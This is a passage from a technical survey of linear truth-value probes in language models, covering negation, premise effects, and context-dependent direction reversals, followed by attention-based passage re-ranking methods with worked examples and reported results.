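Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, raise a related objection to probes trained with labels. Researchers can label only settled, unambiguous statements, and among those, truth coincides with other properties, such as being both true and easy to verify online. In earlier experiments, the two philosophers had shown that such probes can fail on negated statements. They retested probes whose original training data contained no negations. On common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to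 between 40% and 60% once the data included negations, even when the probes had trained on some other negated sentences.

### What negation does to the direction

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (*Truth is Universal*, 2024) replied that such probes fail because models represent truth along two directions instead of one. A general direction separates true statements from false ones, whether or not they contain "not". A polarity-sensitive direction also separates them, but negation swaps the sides on which true and false statements lie.

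| Statement | True? | General direction | Polarity-sensitive direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | + | + |
| Paris is in Japan | no | − | − |
| Paris is not in France | no | − | + |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | + | − |

Both sentences about France get a plus on the polarity-sensitive direction. This fits Marks and Tegmark's suggestion that models also encode how closely two things are associated, since Paris and France are closely associated in both sentences.

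The failure on negations follows from a short calculation. Let t_A be the average state of true affirmative statements minus that of false ones, and let t_N be the same difference for negated statements. The general direction is t_G = (t_A + t_N)/2 and the polarity-sensitive one is t_P = (t_A − t_N)/2. It follows that

t_A · t_N = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

A probe trained on affirmative statements measures how far a state lies along t_A. On negated statements, it therefore works if t_G is longer than t_P, does no better than guessing if they are equally long, and swaps true and false if t_P is longer.

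Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found the last case in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. A direction fitted to affirmative facts had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction had an AUC of 0.954 on the negated facts. *Truth is Universal* reports the two-dimensional pattern in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. It also reports that a classifier built on this pattern was 94% accurate on simple statements.

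Vicidomini also extracted a truth direction almost without labels. The method takes pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", subtracts one hidden state from the other, and finds the direction along which these differences are largest overall. Swapping the two sentences flips the sign of a difference but doesn't change the direction, so the method needs labels only to decide which end means "true". Someone still needs to know the facts to write the pairs. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, this direction had an AUC of 0.938.

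When Vicidomini mixed affirmative and negated pairs, however, the method returned a direction almost identical to the polarity-sensitive one (cosine 0.959) and far from the general one (cosine 0.157). As with "Banana" and "Shed", a method without labels found the feature that varied most instead of truth.

Whether a probe's truth values are consistent also depends on the layer it reads. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layers 4 to 10, the probes were right on nearly all affirmative statements and wrong on nearly all negated ones. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about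 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional pattern is a stage in the model's processing rather than its final representation of truth.

Marks and Tegmark had seen the same progression in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were then at right angles and finally the same, so t_A · t_N went from negative through zero to positive.

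In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer a different reply to Levinstein and Herrmann. They attribute the inconsistency to weaker models rather than to the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. They counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success, which is a lenient standard.

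The choice of layer may also explain part of the pattern. Bao and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong in the instruction-tuned version of that model. The model might have passed for more topics if tested a few layers later.

### Scoring a statement and its opposite together

The CCS loss compares two answers to one question. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, also compare the answers to two opposed statements. In each pair, one statement is safe (S) and one is harmful (H), as with "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". Each is followed once by "Yes" and once by "No", so a CCS probe gives four scores. Accepting S should go with rejecting H, and two measures test whether it does:

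Polar-Consistency = ½ [(p(S yes) − p(H no))² + (p(S no) − p(H yes))²] × sign(p(S yes) − p(H yes)) × sign(p(H no) − p(S no))

Contradiction Index = p(S yes) · p(H yes) + p(S no) · p(H no)

The squared terms in Polar-Consistency are small when the score for accepting one statement is close to the score for rejecting the other. The sign terms make Polar-Consistency negative if the "Yes" scores favour one statement and the "No" scores favour the other. The Contradiction Index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both.

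| Scores for | S yes | S no | H yes | H no | Polar-Consistency | Contradiction Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| accepting S, rejecting H | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| accepting both | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| no preference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Polar-Consistency is hard to interpret. Its ideal value is close to zero, which is also its value for a probe with no preference. Sadiekh and colleagues say negative values indicate that a probe accepts both statements, but the value in the second row is positive, as it will be whenever each statement's "Yes" and "No" scores add up to one. The Contradiction Index separates the three cases more clearly.

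Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. The probes distinguished safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy at 28% of the layers in models with at least 2 billion parameters, compared with 1.6% in smaller models. Instruction-tuned models had lower Polar-Consistency and Contradiction Index values than their base versions. For the larger models, the median values associated with 75% accuracy were 0.055 for Polar-Consistency and 0.410 for the Contradiction Index. If all four scores were symmetrical, an index of 0.41 would correspond to scores of about 0.71 for the accepted answers and 0.29 for the rejected ones, which is coherent but not very decisive.

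A control shows that the probes respond to negation. When Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", the measures in the larger models changed by 0.274 and 0.322, whereas they differed by only 0.030 and 0.073 between negated and reworded pairs. The presence of "not" doesn't reveal the label, because the word occurs in 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones. But the labels concern harm rather than truth, so a direction for socially acceptable opinions would do just as well on this test. Many of the reworded pairs also aren't strict opposites, so a coherent model could reject both statements.

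### Statements that are neither true nor false

All these methods sort statements into true and false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that a probe needs a third class for statements that have no truth value or that the model knows nothing about. If φ is a statement, ¬φ its negation and ζ a threshold above 0.5, then relative to what the model has learned:

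- φ is true if P(φ) ≥ ζ
- φ is false if P(¬φ) ≥ ζ
- φ is neither if both probabilities are below ζ

They built a linear probe with three outputs. It uses every token of a statement, instead of only the last one, and learns which tokens carry the most information. Conformal prediction then uses separate labelled examples to measure how uncertain each output is.

Across 16 models, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found a signal for "neither" that was distinct from the signals for true and false. The signals for true and false were also not always opposites. Both findings count against a single truth direction, on which "neither" can only be a point in the middle. They also count against CCS, whose second term pushes every question towards a firm yes or no, even questions the model can't answer.

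Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also reject the assumption that P(φ) = 1 − P(¬φ). Having a third class, "neither", doesn't by itself justify this. Someone with no idea whether it rained in Lima yesterday can give "it rained" and "it didn't rain" a probability of 0.5 each. Both probabilities fall below the threshold, so the statement counts as "neither", but they still add up to one. The assumption fails more clearly for sentences without a truth value, because there may be no support for either the sentence or its negation.

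### When would truth scores count as beliefs?

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the scores are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** the scores obey logic and probability, stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, and extend to combinations of statements.
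- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the scores works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on the representation to produce its output.

Accuracy is the easiest criterion to meet, and most probes trained with labels meet it on simple facts. The general truth direction is coherent across negation in the middle and later layers of some recent models. Such coherence is weaker evidence in a CCS probe because the training objective directly rewards it.

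Rewording can cause the same problem as negation. "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than seven" mean the same thing, but Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements with "larger than" separated in the opposite direction to those with "smaller than". A probe fitted to the "larger than" statements would tend to label one of these two sentences true and the other false. In the 70B version, both kinds of statement separated along a shared direction.

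To be coherent, truth values must also be right for statements joined by "and" or "or". Bao and colleagues trained probes on single statements in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on pairs joined by either word. All the probes did better than chance, though on three of the six topics they did clearly worse with "or". *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) trained probes on affirmative and negated statements, then tested them on data that included statements joined by "and" and by "or". In LLaMA-3.1-8B, accuracy peaked at layer 16, two layers later than for simple statements. In Gemma-2-9B, only a probe that took polarity into account stayed stable across the later layers.

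Success measured by AUC says surprisingly little here. Imagine a probe that averages the truth values of the two parts and ignores the word between them, so that it outputs 1 if both parts are true, 0.5 if one is, and 0 if neither is. Among sentences with "and", the true ones all score 1 and the false ones score less, so the AUC is perfect. Among sentences with "or", the false ones all score 0 and the true ones score more, so the AUC is perfect again. Yet "Paris is in France and Oslo is in Spain" would get the same score as "Paris is in France or Oslo is in Spain", although only the second is true. A test of coherence should compare such sentences directly. It could also check whether the scores satisfy the rule

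P(A and B) + P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B)

Accuracy is a somewhat stricter test than AUC, because the averaging probe can't classify the mixed cases correctly for both words with a single threshold.

The evidence on uniformity is less favourable. Vicidomini fitted one direction to a mixture of two datasets covering many kinds of facts. It had an AUC of 0.638, compared with 0.841 for a full linear probe. Directions fitted separately to each category of fact differed, but the pattern of differences was positively correlated between every pair of the 14 models tested. Herrmann and Levinstein would accept separate directions if a theory predicted where to look for each one, and a shared pattern is a first step towards such a theory.

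Poulis and colleagues found a further limit with statements that require some reasoning. For single facts, their negations and pairs joined by "and", a probe trained on each task was almost perfect from the early to middle layers. For "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, truth became readable only in much later layers, as it did for arithmetic. The truth directions for these harder tasks were also less stable from layer to layer. Asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the direction, so a truth score depends on both the prompt and the statement.

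The best evidence for use is that Marks and Tegmark made a model treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, by changing its hidden states. They measured this in a task where the model only judges whether statements are true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein want belief to guide other answers as well. In one of their examples, someone asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If a model uses its truth direction as a belief, pushing its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" should make it more likely to recommend the newspaper.

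## Do supporting and contradicting premises shift those truth values correctly?

Truth scores could also show how a premise relates to a hypothesis. A supporting premise should raise the hypothesis's score, a contradicting one should lower it, and an irrelevant one should leave it unchanged. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and two versions of OLMo 7B, one instruction-tuned.

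### Prior, conditional and marginal belief

EntailmentBank, one of the two datasets, combines school science questions with statements that support the right answer. One question asks whether New York's shortest period of daylight occurs in December or June. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is during winter there. They support "December" and contradict "June", so the same premises can be used to test both support and contradiction.

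How a truth value should shift is less obvious when the prompt calls a premise incorrect. For example, the hypothesis H could be that the shortest daylight is in June, and the premise Q that New York is in the northern hemisphere. "Belief" here means only the probability that a probe reads from the hidden state.

- The **prior** belief is the probability of H without any premise.
- The **conditional** belief takes the premise as the prompt states it. If the prompt calls Q incorrect, New York is in the southern hemisphere and June becomes the right answer.
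- The **marginal** belief relies on the model's own view of Q, whatever the prompt claims: P(H | Q)P(Q) + P(H | not Q)P(not Q).

Suppose a model assigns Q a probability of 0.98, and assigns June a probability of 0.05 if Q is true and 0.90 if Q is false. If the prompt then labels Q incorrect, the conditional belief in June is 0.90, but the marginal belief is 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.90, or about 0.07. For a coherent reasoner, the marginal belief equals the prior. In a language model they may differ, because mentioning the hemisphere can lead the model to use a fact it otherwise wouldn't have.

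### The prompts and the probes

Schouten and colleagues varied the premises in four ways and also left them out. For a question about why fog reduces visibility, the variants look like this:

| Premise | Wording in the prompt |
|---|---|
| affirmed | The statement "Fog is made of water droplets." is correct. |
| negated | The statement "Fog is made of water droplets." is incorrect. |
| unrelated | The statement "Clouds / dusts block visible light." is correct. |
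| scrambled | The statement "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk." is correct. |

The other dataset was SNLI. Its prompts mention a picture A and an unrelated picture B. The hypothesis and the relevant captions describe A, while the unrelated and scrambled captions describe B.

Every prompt ends by calling the hypothesis "correct" or "incorrect", and the probes read the hidden state at that word. This gives two states per hypothesis, x⁺ for "correct" and x⁻ for "incorrect", and the score combines them:

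p = ½[p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻)]

If a probe outputs 0.8 for "correct" and 0.3 for "incorrect", the score is 0.75. One set of probes was trained on prompts without premises, and another on prompts with affirmed premises. The first set is the harder test because those probes could not learn the effect of premises in training.

### Contrast-consistent reflection

Besides logistic regression, mass-mean probing and contrast-consistent search (CCS), Schouten and colleagues used a new method called contrast-consistent reflection (CCR). A linear CCS probe looks for a plane that lies between x⁺ and x⁻ at the same distance from both. CCR also requires each state to be the other's mirror image in that plane. If w is a vector of length 1 at right angles to the plane, CCR minimises the average of

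‖x⁺ − (I − 2wwᵀ)x⁻‖

where I is the identity matrix and the bracket reflects x⁻ in the plane. For example, if w = (1, 0), the mirror image of x⁻ = (−0.6, 0.4) is (0.6, 0.4). If x⁺ is (0.6, −0.4), the two states are equally far from the plane on opposite sides, which is all that CCS's consistency term asks for. The CCR loss, however, is 0.8, because the states also differ in the second coordinate.

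CCR probes are easier to train. In Llama 2 7B, 30 CCR probes with different random starting values had identical accuracies after 1,000 training steps, whereas the accuracies of CCS probes still varied. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, later showed that a small change removes the need for random starting values. The squared distance expands to

‖x⁺ − x⁻‖² + 4(w·x⁺)(w·x⁻)

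The first part doesn't depend on w, so the best w makes the product as negative as possible on average. This puts x⁺ and x⁻ far from the plane, on opposite sides. A standard matrix calculation finds this w directly, along with further directions ranked by the same criterion.

The ranking also helps explain why CCS is unreliable on some datasets. On questions about causes and effects, the top direction separated unpleasant events ("His guests went hungry") from pleasant ones ("His guests were gracious"), and the second predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy. On SNLI, no single direction clearly stood out, and the accuracy of CCS ranged from 49% to 90% depending on the starting values. Like CCS, CCR can find a property other than truth.

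### The premise effect and four error scores

Write p(h) for the score of a hypothesis alone, and p(h; q⁺), p(h; q⁻), p(h; q′) and p(h; q̃) for its score after an affirmed, negated, unrelated or scrambled premise. The premise effect is the change that the affirmed premise produces:

PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h)

Four error scores express unwanted behaviour in multiples of this effect:

E1 = |p(h; q̃) − p(h)| / |PE|

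E2 = |p(h; q′) − p(h)| / |PE|

E3 = max{(p(h; q⁻) − p(h)) / PE, 0}

E4 = |p(h; q⁻) − p(h; q⁺)| / |PE|

E1 and E2 are 0 if scrambled and unrelated premises don't change the score, and 1 if they move it as far as the relevant premise does. E3 tests for conditional belief, and is positive when a negated premise moves the score in the same direction as the affirmed one. E4 tests for marginal belief, so it counts any difference between the scores after the affirmed and negated premises as an error. E3 and E4 can't both be 0, and they add up to 1 when the score after the negated premise lies between the score with no premise and the score after the affirmed one.

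For example, the logistic regression probe trained without premises at layer 16 of Llama 2 7B had an average score of 0.50 on EntailmentBank hypotheses alone. For entailed hypotheses, the average was 0.78 after affirmed premises and 0.59 after negated ones. These averages give a premise effect of 0.28, an E3 of 0.09/0.28 = 0.32 and an E4 of 0.19/0.28 = 0.68.

The paper reports 0.21 and 1.36 instead because it computes the errors for each sample and then takes a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values before averaging. For example, the scores of two hypotheses might both rise from 0.50 to 0.78 after the affirmed premise. After the negated premise, one falls to 0.40 and the other stays at 0.78, so the average is again 0.59. E4 is then 1.36 for the first hypothesis and 0 for the second, while E3 is 0 and 1. The mean E3 is therefore 0.50, rather than the 0.32 calculated from the average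 scores. Trimming matters because an error can become very large when the premise has a tiny effect. If the relevant premise moves a score by 0.01 and a scrambled one moves it by 0.05, E1 is 5.

The premise effect of 0.28 may also be too high. The 0.50 is an average over both entailed and contradicted hypotheses, and the entailed ones in EntailmentBank are facts that the model may already know. If those scored above 0.50 without the premises, the premises raised their score by less than 0.28.

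### Irrelevant premises also move the score

The average scores mostly move in the right direction. With the same layer-16 probe, the average score for contradicted hypotheses fell to 0.24 after affirmed premises, and the probe's accuracy was 93%. A direction learned from statements without premises is therefore sensitive to premises. Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe beat chance but was insensitive to the premises.

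The main problem is that irrelevant premises have effects of a similar size. The table shows E1 and E2 on EntailmentBank, at the layer where each probe was most accurate.

| Model and training | CCR | Logistic regression | Mass-mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, without premises | 1.04 and 1.22 | 1.04 and 0.90 | 0.68 and 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B, with premises | 0.56 and 0.67 | 0.52 and 0.58 | 0.51 and 0.61 |
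| Llama 2 13B, without premises | 1.67 and 1.38 | 1.80 and 1.45 | 1.48 and 1.20 |
| Llama 2 13B, with premises | 0.79 and 0.66 | 0.54 and 0.48 | 0.70 and 0.60 |

When probes for the 7B model were trained without premises, a string of random letters typically moved the score about as far as a relevant fact did. Training with premises reduced both errors to roughly 0.4 to 0.7 across the two datasets. The larger model did worse without premises in training, so size didn't solve the problem.

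Some of these errors may be correct responses, because the "unrelated" premises in EntailmentBank are distractors on nearby topics. For example, the fact that clouds block visible light bears on why fog reduces visibility. This explanation doesn't apply to scrambled premises, though, and E1 is about as high as E2.

The format may also contribute. Scrambled premises add the same "The statement … is correct" lines as relevant ones, and those lines are absent from the training data of probes trained without premises. The score after a scrambled premise might therefore be a better baseline for the premise effect than the score with no premise. The improvement from training with premises could also come partly from adapting to the format.

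E1 and E2 also use absolute differences, so random shifts in the score don't cancel out. Suppose a relevant premise always moves the score by 0.1 in the right direction, while a scrambled one raises it by 0.1 half the time and lowers it by 0.1 the other half. The scrambled premises have no effect on average, yet E1 is 1. Relevant premises could therefore still provide a useful signal over many hypotheses when E1 is 1, and the average scores suggest that they do. Publishing the signed shifts as well would distinguish random shifts from consistent ones. Random shifts still cause errors when judging a single claim, because they can't be averaged out.

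### Premises that the prompt calls incorrect

Negated premises had different effects on the two datasets. These are average scores from logistic regression probes on Llama 2 7B, again at their most accurate layers:

| Dataset and training | Entailed, affirmed premise | Entailed, negated premise | No premise | Contradicted, negated premise | Contradicted, affirmed premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
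| EntailmentBank, without premises | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| EntailmentBank, with premises | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| SNLI, without premises | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| SNLI, with premises | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

On EntailmentBank, negating the premises cancelled most of their effect. This is reasonable, because a false premise usually removes a reason to believe the hypothesis without making the hypothesis false.

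On SNLI, much of the effect remained. With a probe trained with premises, entailed hypotheses still scored 0.77 when the prompt called the caption incorrect. Marginal belief doesn't explain this well, since the model has no access to the picture and so no independent basis for judging the caption. Shared words may explain part of it. A person might also reason that "A man dressed in a funky outfit is playing guitar" could be incorrect only about the outfit, so a man could still be playing guitar.

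The probe trained on SNLI without premises scored entailed hypotheses higher after a negated caption (0.75) than after an affirmed one (0.67), which is wrong for both conditional and marginal belief. Schouten and colleagues suspect that clues in SNLI's hypotheses influenced the probe.

In the later layers of OLMo 7B, probes on the instruction-tuned model made more E4 errors relative to E3 errors than probes on the base model. The tuned model's states depended more on whether the prompt called a premise correct, as one would expect if instruction tuning makes models more likely to accept earlier statements as true.

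### Moving the premise along the truth direction

The experiments so far change only the text, so they do not show whether the model uses the truth direction to relate a hypothesis to its premises.

Schouten and colleagues tested this by changing hidden states in Llama 2 13B. In EntailmentBank prompts with affirmed premises, they moved the premises' hidden states towards "false" by the distance between the average true and false states. They did this at the word "correct" and the full stop after it, in layers 8 to 14, and then scored the hypothesis along the same direction. Entailed hypotheses became less probable and contradicted ones more probable, as they should. The largest change was about ten percentage points, and logistic regression directions had less effect than mass-mean or CCR directions. For comparison, replacing "correct" with "incorrect" in the premises lowered the average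 score of entailed hypotheses by 9 to 28 points in this model, depending on the probe.

This is evidence that a premise's position along the truth direction partly determines the position of a related hypothesis. The direction can't be the only mediator of the premise's influence, because the effect of a true premise also depends on its content. "New York is in the northern hemisphere" supports December and counts against June, so the model must carry that content forward too.

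Alternatively, the push may have simply damaged the premise, which would also lower the scores of entailed hypotheses towards 0.5 and raise those of contradicted ones towards it. Pushing a negated premise towards "true" is a better test, since damage alone shouldn't move the scores further from 0.5. Schouten and colleagues also ran this test, and the changes again stayed within about ten points. Pushes of the same length in random directions would be another check.

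Schouten and colleagues leave probes for the relation between premise and hypothesis to future work. Used together with truth scores for both statements, such a probe could help show whether an inconsistent answer arose because the model represented the premise as false, misjudged how the two statements are related, or both.

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on entailment and contradiction inputs to predict whether the model's answer would be right. The models got almost all contradictions wrong and succeeded on entailments, so the relation alone nearly determined whether an answer was right. The paper therefore warns that its probes may decode the answer the model is already going to give instead of any reasoning about the relation.

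### Context can turn the direction itself

When we use a fixed probe, we assume that context moves statements along an unchanged truth direction. If the direction turns by an angle θ, the probe measures only cos θ of the separation between true and false statements. This is half the separation at 60 degrees and none at 90 degrees, and beyond that the probe swaps true and false.

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured this angle in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They told each model to support or refute a statement, with and without a passage about it. For each statement, they took the hidden state just before a true completion and subtracted the state just before a false one. The resulting vectors with and without the passage were almost at right angles in the early layers. They were most closely aligned in the middle layers, but never completely.

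Relevant passages often turned the vector further than irrelevant text did, but not reliably. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, passages that contradicted the model's memory turned it 13 to 22 degrees further than five kinds of irrelevant text did. On one set of legal documents, however, random words turned it 11 degrees further than the relevant passage did. In the two smaller models, relevance mostly affected the vector's length.

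These vectors may not represent truth. Swapping which completion of a statement counts as true reverses both vectors but doesn't change their lengths or the angle between them. Adarsh and colleagues would therefore have obtained the same lengths and angles if the vectors encoded only the instruction to support or refute.

### Directions that reverse during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found reversals in Gemma 3 27B using ordinary labels for truth. They paired yes-or-no questions with both answers and trained a logistic regression on the hidden state at "Yes" or "No" to find a direction that separates true answers from false ones. The training questions covered general matters, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then tracked the direction's margin through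 a conversation. The margin is the true answer's score minus the false answer's score, summed over the questions. When it is negative, false answers tend to score as more true than the true ones.

A short prompt that declared it "opposite day" and gave two examples of wrong answers reversed the margin. The direction then scored wrong answers to new science questions as true, which suggests that it tracked the answer expected in the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new direction on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to score the true answer higher even when the conversation called for the false one.

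They tested the new direction on two longer conversations. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, a model talks about the power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Other models had produced these texts, and Gemma processed them as though it had written the replies. The margin stayed positive for general questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" A consciousness conversation with Gemma itself had a similar effect.

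Gemma's own accuracy on the chakra questions also fell, from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. The opposite-day training may therefore have been too narrow a control. It could have fitted the direction to that one situation while leaving it to track the expected answer in others.

Some results fit poorly with the idea that the reversal is conditional belief, with the model taking earlier statements in the conversation as true. When Gemma processed an argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the speaker, although the earlier statements remained in the context. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun changed the margin very little. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations follow the role the model is playing. A final exchange in the chakra conversation,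 in which the model criticised its earlier replies, moved the margin partway back.

The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma, and the 4B version showed little change. CCS was no more robust, and after a long conversation its directions often did worse than chance even on general questions.

The effect of an intervention can also reverse. In a separate test, Lampinen and colleagues found that steering Gemma along one direction made it more likely to answer "yes" when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, steering along the same direction made "no" more likely on the chakra questions. After the consciousness conversation, it still made "yes" more likely.

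These results make a fixed probe hard to check. It could pass a test on general facts in the middle of a conversation while rating false answers on the topic under discussion as true. It could also miss contradictions between distant parts of a conversation. If a model denies having experiences at the beginning and claims to have them at the end, a probe that scores each statement where it occurs might rate both as true. Scoring both statements without the conversation would avoid this, but would also remove any premises that gave the model a good reason to change its answer.

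## Do attention weights show which passages are relevant to a question?

Irrelevant premises often moved truth scores about as far as relevant ones did, so changes in truth scores are a poor way to find the text relevant to a claim. Attention weights are a more direct candidate, because they determine how much a question's tokens draw on each passage in the prompt. Researchers have used them for re-ranking, in which a fast search method retrieves perhaps 100 passages and a language model then reorders them by relevance.

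### Why the passages come first

The causal mask lets a question attend to the passages only if they come before it, so re-ranking prompts put the passages first and the question last.

When the question comes after the passages, each question token divides a total attention weight of one among them. The resulting scores are relative, so some passage will rank first even if none is relevant. When the question comes first, one could still read the weights from each passage back to the question, but these wouldn't compare the passages directly because each passage token's weights sum to one separately.

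The passages come before the question, so their hidden states can't depend on it, and a program can compute them once and reuse them for several questions. However, a passage's hidden states can depend on earlier passages but not later ones, so its score may depend on its place in the list.

### In-context re-ranking

Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024), in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, introduced a method called in-context re-ranking. It adds up the attention from the question's tokens to each passage token, over all heads in all layers. If Q is the set of question tokens and a(k → j) is the weight from question token k to passage token j, the score of token j is

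s(j | Q) = (1/|Q|) Σ_heads Σ_(k in Q) a(k → j)

These sums are biased, because models attend strongly to titles, names and punctuation, and to passages at the beginning and end of the prompt, whatever the question is. Chen and colleagues therefore run the prompt again with "N/A" in place of the question, and subtract:

s(j) = s(j | question) − s(j | "N/A")

They drop any token whose result is more than two standard deviations below the passage's average, then add up the remaining results to score the passage.

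This example uses invented weights for one head, two passages and the two-token question "Who directed". Each number is the total weight on a passage's tokens.

| | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from "Who" | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Attention from "directed" | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Average with "N/A" as the question | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Difference | 0.03 | 0.18 |

The remaining weight goes to the instructions and to the question itself. Passage A gets more attention than B, but A gets nearly as much when there is no real question. The question adds 0.18 to B's attention and only 0.03 to A's, so B ranks first. The method adds up these increases over 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B.

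Chen and colleagues used attention to re-rank the top 100 results from BM25, a keyword search method, on TREC data and nine datasets from BEIR, a collection of search tests on subjects such as medicine and finance. With Llama 3.1 8B, reading attention gave an average NDCG@10 of 49.1 out of 100, compared with 40.1 for BM25 and 48.6 for RankGPT, which prompts the same model to write out a ranking. The paper's summary reports a lead of 8.4 points over RankGPT on these tests, but that average gives more weight to datasets with more questions. The lead is 0.5 points when every dataset counts equally. With Mistral 7B it was 6.5 points, partly because Mistral wrote a correctly formatted ranking only 34.3% of the time. Reading attention always produces a ranking, and it needs only two runs of the model regardless of the number of passages.

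### What the subtraction corrects

Without the subtraction, the score with Llama fell from 76.1 to 71.3 on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and from 38.1 to 28.8 on FiQA, a set of financial questions. Keeping the subtraction but reading attention from only the last question token lowered the scores more, to 68.2 and 24.4. Much of the useful signal is therefore at earlier tokens of the question.

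A passage with more tokens can collect a larger share of a question token's attention, even though that token's weights sum to one. Chen and colleagues argue that the fixed sum leaves long passages with no advantage, but this doesn't follow. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, tested more than 4,000 cases in which the relevant passage was at most a fifth as long as the longest irrelevant one. When they used all of Llama's heads, the relevant passage outscored the long one in only 31% of cases without the subtraction and 59% with it.

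The order of the passages also affects the result. Tran and colleagues re-ranked 40 passages retrieved by a small embedding model. Across 15 BEIR datasets, using all of Llama's attention heads gave an average score of 50.2 when the passages were in the embedding model's order, but 48.1 when they were shuffled. The embedding model's own ranking scored 49.1, so some of the method's success depends on receiving passages that are already in a good order.

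### Heads that copy and heads that match

Adding up all the heads treats them as equally informative, which is unlikely. Earlier work by Wu and colleagues had identified "retrieval heads" using a test that hides one sentence in a long irrelevant text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. While the model writes its answer, a head copies a token if its largest attention weight is on that same token in the hidden sentence. If g is the set of answer tokens that the head copies and a is the set of all answer tokens,

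retrieval score = |g ∩ a| / |a|

A head that copies four tokens of a five-token answer scores 0.8, but one that matches a question to a passage that uses different words might score zero because it has no exact word to copy.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, measure attention from the question instead of from the answer. For a question q with a set D* of passages labelled relevant, the score of head h is

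QRscore_h(q) = (1/|q|) Σ_(d in D*) Σ_(t in q) Σ_(u in d) A_h(t → u)

where A_h(t → u) is the head's weight from question token t to passage token u. If passage B is the relevant one in the example above, that head has a QRscore of 0.30.

Zhang and colleagues average this score over 70 labelled questions from LongMemEval, a test of memory for long chat histories, and keep the heads with the highest averages. They leave these questions out of the evaluation. They keep 16 heads in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and 32 in Llama 3.1 70B, about 1% to 2% of the heads. To rank passages, they average the attention of these heads and subtract the "N/A" score as before.

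The two criteria pick out mostly different heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 8 heads were in the top 32 on both lists. To see why the new heads rank passages better, Zhang and colleagues compared several selections on shuffled BEIR passages, using 16 heads each time except when they used all of them:

| Heads in Llama 3.1 8B | Average NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| random | 37.5 |
| all | 42.8 |
| chosen by copying, hidden-sentence test | 43.4 |
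| chosen by QRscore, hidden-sentence test | 46.8 |
| chosen by QRscore, real search questions | 47.5 |

Most of the improvement over the copying heads came from the new score, and using real questions added less than a point. The random heads did almost as well as BM25 (38.4), so many heads seem to carry a weak relevance signal.

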